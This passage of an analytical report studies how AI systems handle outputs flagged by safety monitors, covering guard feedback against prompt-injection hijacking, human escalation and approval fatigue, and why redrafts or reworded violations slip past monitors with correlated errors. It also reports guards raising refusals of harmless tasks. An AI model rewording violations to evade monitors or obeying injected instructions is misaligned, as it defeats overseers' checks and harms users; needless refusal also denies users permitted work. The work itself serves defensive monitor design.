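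They tested it on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions. The attack text appeared in the user's request or in a tool's output. Across four agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the share of original tasks completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. A hijacked agent often abandoned the user's task, so redirecting it improved both measures.

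The comparison with other guards shows what the update decision contributes. ToolSafe, an earlier system, responds to a flag with a general hint, such as a suggestion to try safer tools. ToolSafe has no results for GPT-5.1, so the averages below cover only the other three agents, Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Requests refused |
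|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guard | 83% | 20% | 6% |
| ToolSafe, with a general hint | 6% | 8% | 60% |
| TRIAD with ToolSafe's guard | 8% | 11% | 75% |
| TRIAD with its own guard before training | 5% | 21% | 70% |
| TRIAD with its trained guard | 9% | 67% | 25% |

The guard stopped more attacks before it was trained, mostly by refusing. After it was trained to ask for new plans, it let through about four more attacks per 100 cases but saved about 46 more of the users' tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack can do. The second-to-last row also shows that the option to request an update isn't enough, because an untrained guard rarely uses it well.

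Even a correct warning may not change what an agent does. In an earlier test, Sun and colleagues evaluated guards that mostly classify plans as safe or unsafe. The guards detected 58.57% of the injected attacks on average, but the system blocked less than 37.26% of those detected. Claude Code and Codex don't need the agent's cooperation to stop an action, because a denied action doesn't run.

Few plans needed repeated revision. Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93.4% led to a decision to proceed or refuse after one more revision, and 2.5% reached the limit. These figures rely on the guard's own verdicts. The attack figures are more reliable because the benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent ever uses the attacker's tool, even if it later apologizes or changes course.

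The same rule makes the benchmark a poor test for paraphrased violations. Each attack names one tool, and only using that tool counts as a violation, so an agent that reached the same forbidden result with another tool would score as safe. TRIAD's results are therefore good evidence that specific feedback can bring a hijacked agent back to its task, but weak evidence about an agent that keeps looking for ways to reach a goal of its own.

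The benefit was also smaller for GPT-5.1, the agent that was hardest to hijack. When the attack came through a tool's output, GPT-5.1 completed 70.42% of the original tasks without a guard and 72.75% with TRIAD, while successful attacks fell from 27.43% to 11.37%. Newer models may resemble GPT-5.1 more than the others in this respect. On a second benchmark, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 0–4% without a guard to 12.5–19.3% with TRIAD, depending on the agent. With Qwen3-32B, TRIAD lengthened the average step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds.

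### When the danger depends on the situation

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, studied dangers that are harder to spot than an injected instruction to ignore the user. They took ordinary computer tasks that an agent could already complete and changed the environment so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history. Deleting all of it would complete the request but also destroy data the user wanted to keep.

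The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guard was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did best among the guards tested on single actions. When the guard blocked an action, it returned a reason, and the agent could propose up to two more actions. If the guard blocked those too, the run ended.

| 45 tasks | Completed safely | Completed with damage | Stopped after retries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guard | 28 | 17 | – |
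| Guard with feedback and two retries | 28 | 15 | 2 |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one, stopped another damaging run, and stopped one run that had been safe without it. These changes are too few to establish whether retrying helps or harms, but the experiment does show that the guard prevented little of the damage. The guard classified 79.9% of actions correctly across all the single-action tests, but only half of those taken from these altered tasks.

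TRIAD and OSGuard both return an explanation and allow a small number of revisions, so the retry procedure alone can't explain why one helped so much more than the other. The difference more likely comes from detection. Sun and colleagues trained their guard on injected instructions much like those in the test, whereas the OSGuard monitor had to infer from the screen which files or settings the user would want to keep. For tasks that require this kind of inference, an operator would do better to give the monitor more of the facts it needs before tuning a retry limit. Claude Code now does this for commands that could discard unsaved work, by checking whether there is any and passing the result to the classifier.

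## Escalating to a person or a more careful monitor

When a system escalates a flag, it holds the output and passes the decision to a person or a more careful monitor. The model writes nothing new until the reviewer decides, so only the flagged draft can reach the user. With regenerating or revising, a reworded violation could still get past the monitor on a later attempt. Escalation adds harm only if the reviewer approves a draft that the monitor was right to flag.

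In the worked example, the monitor flags 725 of 1,000 drafts on violation-prone prompts, and 720 of those are violations. Only 36 of the 720 are paraphrased, because the monitor passed the other 144 paraphrased violations. A reviewer who stopped every overt violation but approved every paraphrased one would raise the number of violations that users see from 180 to 216. Regenerating once raises it to about 310. Escalation would let through more violations than regenerating once if the reviewer approved more than 18% of the flagged violations. On ordinary prompts, a perfect reviewer would release the 45 compliant drafts that blocking discards, without adding to the 20 violations the monitor missed.

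### What the user sees during a review

In Claude Code the user is also the reviewer, so the session waits at a permission prompt. A customer in a live chat needs to be told about the wait, so the kettle shop could show a fixed message such as "A colleague is checking this answer and will email you within the hour". If nobody reviews the draft in time, the safe default is to send a stock reply, because releasing unreviewed drafts would let violations through whenever the reviewers fell behind.

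OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. When the automated monitor flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, encourages the user to reach out to them directly, and suggests ways to start the conversation. OpenAI holds the notification until a small team of trained people decides whether to send it, with a target of under an hour.

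### When a review is worth its cost

Statisticians call this choice the reject option, because the classifier can decline to classify a case. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for using it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes, in which either mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2. The classifier should then decide only if it is more than 80% sure, and how far above 80% makes no difference.

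A monitor's two kinds of mistake usually have different costs. Suppose showing a violation costs $100, blocking a compliant reply costs $5 and a review costs $1. If p is the probability that the output is a violation, the expected cost is 100p dollars for showing it and 5(1 − p) dollars for blocking it. Review is worthwhile when both exceed $1, which happens when p is between 1% and 80%. If a review cost more than about $4.76, it would never be worthwhile.

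This assumes the reviewer is always right. The last column of the table instead assumes a reviewer who misjudges 5% of violations and 5% of compliant replies, and it includes the effect of those mistakes.

| Probability of a violation | Show | Block | Perfect review | Review with 5% errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% (a reply that looks safe) | $0.50 | $4.98 | $1.00 | $1.27 |
| 13% (a flag in the Microsoft benchmark) | $13.00 | $4.35 | $1.00 | $1.87 |
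| 64% (a flag on the example's ordinary prompts) | $64.00 | $1.80 | $1.00 | $4.29 |
| 99% (a flag on its violation-prone prompts) | $99.00 | $0.05 | $1.00 | $5.95 |

With the less reliable reviewer, review is worthwhile only when p is between about 1.3% and 38%. The upper limit falls so far because blocking does little harm here, while wrongly approving a violation does a lot. So a person's time is best spent on flags that are probably false alarms, and a flag on a violation-prone prompt should lead to a block without review.

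The rule also needs reasonably accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. An operator could similarly use human-labeled outputs to set thresholds for each category of harm. But no choice of thresholds helps with a paraphrased violation that the monitor scores at 0.5%, which would reach the user without review.

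### The number of reviews

At a million outputs a day, auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4% would send about 4,000 compliant outputs to reviewers. If each took two minutes to review and a reviewer could do six hours of this work a day, handling the false alarms alone would take about 22 people. At the 8.6% rate of the filter in the Microsoft benchmark, it would take about 480.

Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a growing backlog. A team of 20 would clear 3,600 cases a day and fall 400 further behind each day, so after ten days a new case would wait more than a day. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, says in its summary of the story *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* that a tiny group can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

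With one violation per 1,000 outputs, as in the auto mode example, about five flags in six would be false alarms, so most of what the reviewers read would be harmless. Reviews would also intrude on users' privacy, because strangers would needlessly read up to 4,000 people's outputs a day. A company that considers only reviewers' wages, and not this loss of privacy, will escalate too much.

### How well people review

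Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Its first account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine.

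Frequent permission prompts had led many users to stop reviewing altogether. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

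| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked about the same share throughout. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

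Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5.2%, top row), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If people and the classifier erred independently, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot, and having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

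These findings may not fully apply to escalation. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no codebase of their own to lose. They also saw every request, most of them presumably harmless. A reviewer of escalated cases sees only those a monitor has flagged, and knowing this should make the reviewer more alert. But even early in a session the testers missed five in six dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make them reliable. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked.

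With the costs used above, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of violations would not be worth consulting at any probability, even if they never rejected a compliant reply. On the violation-prone prompts in the worked example, this reviewer would approve 622 of the 720 flagged violations. With the 180 that the monitor had already missed, the total would be 802 violations, more than with unlimited regeneration.

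Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

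Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, could also undermine escalation. A reviewer who trusts the monitor will uphold its flags, including the false alarms, so the review takes time but produces the same result as blocking. A reviewer worn down by false alarms is more likely to make the opposite mistake and approve a real violation. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, treat design and context as causes of the bias, which suggests that warning reviewers about it won't be enough.

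### A second, slower monitor

A more careful monitor, such as a larger model or the same model given time to reason, can replace a human reviewer. It responds in seconds, and fatigue doesn't affect its reviews.

A person or second monitor that reviews only the outputs flagged by the first monitor can clear those outputs but can't catch any that the first monitor missed. This review can therefore reduce false alarms but not misses, and it adds misses when it clears outputs that were rightly flagged. In auto mode, false alarms fell and misses rose.

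The arrangement can still beat a single monitor if the first stage is strict enough. At the stricter threshold from the section on regenerating, the first monitor passes 75% of compliant drafts, 40% of paraphrased violations and 1% of overt ones. Suppose the second monitor clears 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags. The results per 1,000 ordinary prompts are as follows.

| Arrangement | Compliant replies shown | Violations shown |
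|---|---:|---:|
| Original threshold, block every flag | 855 | 20 |
| Strict threshold, block every flag | 675 | 9 |
| Strict threshold, second monitor reviews flags | 878 | 18 |

Adding the second monitor doubles the number of violations that get through compared with the strict first stage alone, but it also restores about 200 good replies. Together, the two monitors let through slightly fewer violations and lose slightly fewer good replies than the original monitor.

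To reduce misses, the second monitor has to read some of the outputs that the first one passed. Reading all of them would be slow and expensive. Reading only those with middling scores is cheaper but will miss many paraphrased violations, because they score low. The second monitor also needs to make different mistakes from the first. Lu and colleagues' results on verifiers suggest choosing a model from another family.

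At least in Claude Code, the user has an advantage over any model because they know what they agreed to. Most of the classifier's misses there were mistakes about what the user had consented to, but the user is never asked about an action the classifier misses.

### Human review in chat services

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the fullest published description of human review in a chat service. By OpenAI's account, classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools look for signs of trouble in what users write and do. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a more detailed review.

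A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get an in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Few cases are referred to the police. OpenAI reported over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny. Other companies seem to work in a similar way. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report that says Anthropic's systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office and a human review followed.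 Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

Escalation would hold ChatGPT's reply while staff read the conversation. OpenAI describes no such step in this kind of review, so a harmful reply may reach the user long before anyone looks at it. Reviewers can close the account to prevent further harmful exchanges, but they can't take back a reply that has already been sent. The Trusted Contact notification is closer to escalation because a person must approve it before it is sent.

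### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. An assistant that ranks job applicants would fall into these categories, but a shop's chatbot that answers questions about kettles probably would not.

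*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

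Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control or asylum when this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason was that technical standards were late. The first appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt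 until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The tester study suggests that a formal approval step can achieve little. An organization could give someone the authority to stop the system and train them about automation bias, but still show them a prompt every minute. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context. Workload is part of that context, and the organization using the system largely controls it.

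### Saving review for the cases that need it

Escalating every flag can't scale, as the numbers above show, and this is the usual objection to escalation. But a system only needs to escalate the cases that automatic responses handle worst. These are mostly uncertain flags where a mistake in either direction would be serious, such as an agent's request to delete records that may or may not be obsolete. A fresh draft will usually resolve a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, and fixed text is safer and uses fewer resources when a violation is nearly certain.

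If these make up 5% of the roughly 4,800 flags a day, counting both false alarms and violations caught, there would be 240 cases a day to review. Seven people could split them and spend ten minutes on each.

Some engineering teams already divide the work like this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Its developer shelved the prototype when auto mode became available, but still checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when Claude is working on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

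Sending 10% of actions to a person would still be far too many for a large service, since people would have to review 100,000 actions a day for every million the service handles. But people seem to engage more when they are asked bigger questions less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

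An operator can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping a few known violations into the queue, as in the tester study. If the reviewers approve many of them, blocking flagged outputs instead of escalating them would be cheaper and safer.

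## Why a second attempt can slip through, and how to check it

Every response to a flag, except substituting fixed text or escalating, produces new output, and the monitor may miss a violation in it. The argument that these second attempts favor violations the monitor misses has four premises.

1. The monitor's misses cluster in certain wordings.
2. The model that produces the replacement can write violations in those wordings.
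3. The response to the flag makes such violations more likely, relative to compliant answers, than they were in first drafts.
4. The same monitor judges the replacement.

If all four premises hold, a replacement that passes the monitor is more likely to be a violation than a first draft that passes. Each premise fails for at least one kind of response or monitor.

### Testing the premises

Guard models can mistake surface wording for safety, as Pinneri and Louizos found in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) and Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). This makes a monitor's errors cluster around certain wordings, which affects every response to a flag where the monitor screens the new output. If a monitor's errors were purely random, like the simulated ones in Wong and colleagues' experiment, rewording a violation would not improve its chances of passing.

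Models can also produce violations on prompts where a single test finds none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, sampling 10,000 replies per request from each model. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it wrote a single reply, always choosing the most likely next token. Across 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, which did best, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. An automatic judge labeled the replies, and with 10,000 per request, some of the rare harmful ones may be labeling errors.

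A violation that appears once in 10,000 drafts hardly matters when a system redraws only once or twice. The risk that a retry will also break the rule comes mainly from the much smaller number of prompts that often produce violations. Fixed text and escalation avoid this risk because no model writes a new response. The risk is also small when the rewriter seldom breaks the rule, as seemed to be the case in Hu and colleagues' benchmark.

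Whether a response to a flag makes missed violations more likely depends partly on what the model learns from it. If the model receives feedback, the effect depends on whether it repairs its draft or only rewords it. Regenerating teaches the model nothing and leaves its mix of drafts on that prompt unchanged, but it still makes missed violations more likely, because the prompts that lead to a flag are not a random sample of all prompts.

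Passing the prompt to another model may not avoid the problem. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on individual competition mathematics problems, even though different companies built the two models. If safety violations follow the same pattern, a prompt that draws them from one model will often draw them from another.

A system can avoid having the same monitor judge the result by having a person review the draft or a different monitor check the replacement. Showing the replacement unchecked is worse than reusing the same monitor, because overt violations then get through along with reworded ones.

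### A flag as evidence about the prompt

Suppose 1% of prompts are violation-prone, and the model's drafts for them are violations 90% of the time. For the other 99% of prompts, its drafts are violations 1% of the time. On both kinds of prompt, the monitor misses 20% of violations and flags 5% of compliant drafts.

On a violation-prone prompt, the monitor flags 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5%, of drafts. On an ordinary prompt, it flags 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.75%. (Stroebl and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that unit tests reject a program on an easy or a hard exercise.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged prompt is violation-prone is

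(0.01 × 0.725) / (0.01 × 0.725 + 0.99 × 0.0575) = 11%.

The monitor misses violations in 0.38% of first drafts. For a redraw after a flag, the figure is 0.11 × 0.18 + 0.89 × 0.002, or 2.2%, about six times as high. The rate is higher because redraws go disproportionately to the prompts on which the model does worst, not because the model has changed or received any information about the flag.

Each further flag strengthens the evidence.

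| Draw | Chance that the prompt is violation-prone | Draft is a missed violation | Draft is compliant and passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 0.38% | 93% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.2% | 84% |
| 3 | 62% | 11% | 42% |
| 4 | 95% | 17% | 13% |

For each missed violation, the first draw produces about 247 compliant replies, the second 38, the third fewer than four, and the fourth fewer than one.

Differences between prompts have a similar effect in mathematics. Iyengar reports that on a set of 128 problems, Llama 3 8B succeeds on an average of 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

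The table is calculated as if false alarms struck ordinary prompts at random, but they probably cluster on certain prompts. In the extreme case, all the false alarms come from 5% of ordinary prompts, where the monitor flags every compliant draft. The chance that a redraw is a missed violation then stays at 2.2%, but the chance that it is a compliant reply that passes the monitor falls from 84% to 13%.

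For mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems, Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, reaches the same rule as Meir and colleagues, that attempts should rotate among the unsolved problems if nothing else distinguishes them. Using past results can improve on this rule. On the hardest set, a policy that used a related model's success rates on the same problems raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. For new problems, difficulty estimates that take little compute, such as those based on the problem's text, added at most 1.7 percentage points.

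The kettle shop's customers keep asking the same questions, so it could similarly record which types lead to confirmed violations and stop redrawing on the worst types. Bae's gain almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. Showing fixed text instead of redrawing avoids this weakness.

### A cap and a stricter threshold

The table below shows the effect of several safeguards on 100,000 prompts from the same example. If the last permitted draft also fails, the system shows fixed text. The stricter threshold halves the miss rate to 10% and raises the false-alarm rate to 25%, roughly the tradeoff measured earlier on phishing emails.

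| Response to a flag | Violations shown | Compliant replies shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show fixed text | 378 | 93,205 |
| Redraw once | 520 | 98,627 |
| Redraw up to twice | 615 | 98,985 |
| Redraw once, with a stricter threshold for the redraw | 449 | 97,486 |
| Redraw once, adding a second monitor with independent errors | 406 | 98,356 |
| Redraw once, adding a second monitor with the same errors | 520 | 98,627 |

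A cap on attempts limits how often the model can produce a violation that the monitor misses, but it also loses the good replies that later attempts would have produced. Here the second redraw adds 358 compliant replies and 95 violations, so it is worthwhile only if a violation does less than about four times as much harm as a compliant reply does good. For the first redraw, the limit is about 38 times. An operator with these figures would probably allow only one redraw.

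A stricter threshold makes sense after a flag because redraws come from a different mix of prompts than first drafts do. In this example, 1.9% of first drafts are violations, compared with 11% of redraws, so a redraw is more likely to be a violation than a first draft with the same monitor score. Using the stricter threshold only on redraws loses about 16 compliant replies for each violation it prevents. Using it on first drafts would flag about 104 more compliant drafts for each extra violation caught, although redraws would recover many of them.

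Some monitors have no suitable stricter setting because they use only a few distinct scores. A stricter setting also does little to help when a harmless prompt was flagged for its vocabulary, since the monitor will usually flag the redraw too. If the user asks again in different words, the operator should hesitate to keep the stricter setting. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a flag on the old wording is weaker evidence about the new one.

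### A second monitor with different errors

If two monitors each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same violations, the joint miss rate stays at 20%. When either monitor can block a reply, two independent false-alarm rates of 5% combine to 9.75%. Using the second monitor only on redraws limits the extra false alarms and computation to the roughly 6% of turns with a flag.

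Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much monitors of agents' actions overlap in what they miss. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One monitor was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
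|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an effective number of monitors, which is the number of independent monitors with the same average miss rate that would do as well as the pair. Two language models were equivalent to 1.21 to 1.57 independent monitors, and the rules paired with one language model were equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13. At those values, if each monitor missed 20%, both monitors would miss roughly 8–14% with two language models and 3–6% with the rules and a language model.

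The results for rules need some caution because Yang's statistical tests did not establish that the errors were independent, and nobody was adapting the actions to get past the monitors. The rules also missed 52.9% of the violations in a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover. A monitor that misses this many adds little, even if its errors are independent. On another research team's set of risky commands, the errors of paired rules and language models were only about midway between independent and fully shared.

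Using a second language model from another company doesn't seem to prevent shared misses. A DeepSeek judge shared about as many misses with Yang's other judges as judges from a single company did with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

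*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that judges from different model families did not consistently make different errors. Training a second copy of the same judge from a different random starting point helped even less, adding only 0.11 to the effective number of judges. This qualifies the earlier advice, based on Lu and colleagues' work, to choose a second monitor from another family. Their experiments paired a model that writes answers with one that checks them. A different family may well help there but add little when both models are checking.

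Iyengar's results on repeated verdicts suggest that asking the same monitor again is usually a poor substitute. He also shows that, given enough attempts, a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

Pairing a text classifier with a probe, which reads a language model's internal activity, is more promising than pairing it with another text classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic combined a probe on the model that wrote the replies with a separate classifier that read the text. The probe's scores and the classifier's were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the combination missed fewer harmful replies than the probe alone, the classifier alone or the two text classifiers combined.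 The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

The final version ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checked everything and sent about 5.5% to the text classifier, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, and if a different model writes the replacement, that model needs its own probe.

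The useful test of a second monitor is how many of the first monitor's misses it catches. Testing it alone won't show whether it is worth adding. When Yang added rules for cloud actions, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no more of the violations that three language models together had missed. Miss rates can also mislead when a monitor defers cases to a person. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 violations. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, so an operator with no reviewers should use the higher figure.

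Finding enough missed violations for this test takes a lot of reading, but less if people read second attempts. In the example above, they would have to read about 12,400 first drafts that passed to find 50 misses, but only about 2,000 redraws that passed. With 50 misses, they could estimate the share that the second monitor catches to within about 14 percentage points.

An operator can also make the first monitor less sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give the same score to replies with the same meaning, which cut the variation in scores by about 58% and slightly improved average accuracy. But averaging the scores during training made the guards more consistent partly by making them more inclined to call everything safe, so the researchers had to use a more cautious target.

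Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on more varied safe replies were much less prone to the mistake they studied. In other guards, suppressing a small number of internal components, without retraining, removed about four-fifths of these failures on their main tests.

### Withholding the reason and comparing the drafts

Withholding the monitor's reason for flagging an output makes it harder for the model to tailor its next draft to the monitor, but unintentional mistakes then take longer to fix. One compromise is to tell the model only which rule it broke.

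Sun and colleagues wrote another for guards that had not learned to choose among their three decisions. The agent sees the guard's comments on its proposed action, with a notice that they do not specify how severe the problem is, and must decide for itself whether to refuse or propose a different action. It gets an explanation, but no score that it could lower step by step. It may also refuse a task that needed only a small correction, because it can't tell how serious the problem is.

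Comparing the new output with the flagged one gives the second check information that the first check lacked, but most monitors judge a revised reply by itself. In the kettle example, comparing the cosmetic repair with the flagged draft makes it plain that both make the same promise. Even small models can recognize shared meaning, at least in short texts. Pinneri and Louizos used a model with 4 billion parameters to check that rewordings kept the original meaning. On a standard test, when the model judged two sentences very similar, it was right more than 90% of the time.

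The comparing model can't reject every new reply that means the same as the flagged draft, though. In the example with 100,000 prompts, about three-quarters of flags are false alarms, and a good revision of a harmless draft should keep its meaning. The model therefore has to identify what broke the rule in the flagged draft, then check whether the new reply still contains it. If it finds nothing wrong with the flagged draft, the case is a good candidate for human review.

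A fresh model should compare the two drafts. It should see the rule but not the earlier feedback, which seemed to inflate the judge's scores in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment. The extra call adds some delay on flagged turns. The comparison is most useful after revising or rewriting, because the new draft may break the rule in a way unrelated to the first violation. For an agent, the model has to compare the effects of the two actions, since a different command can have the same forbidden result.
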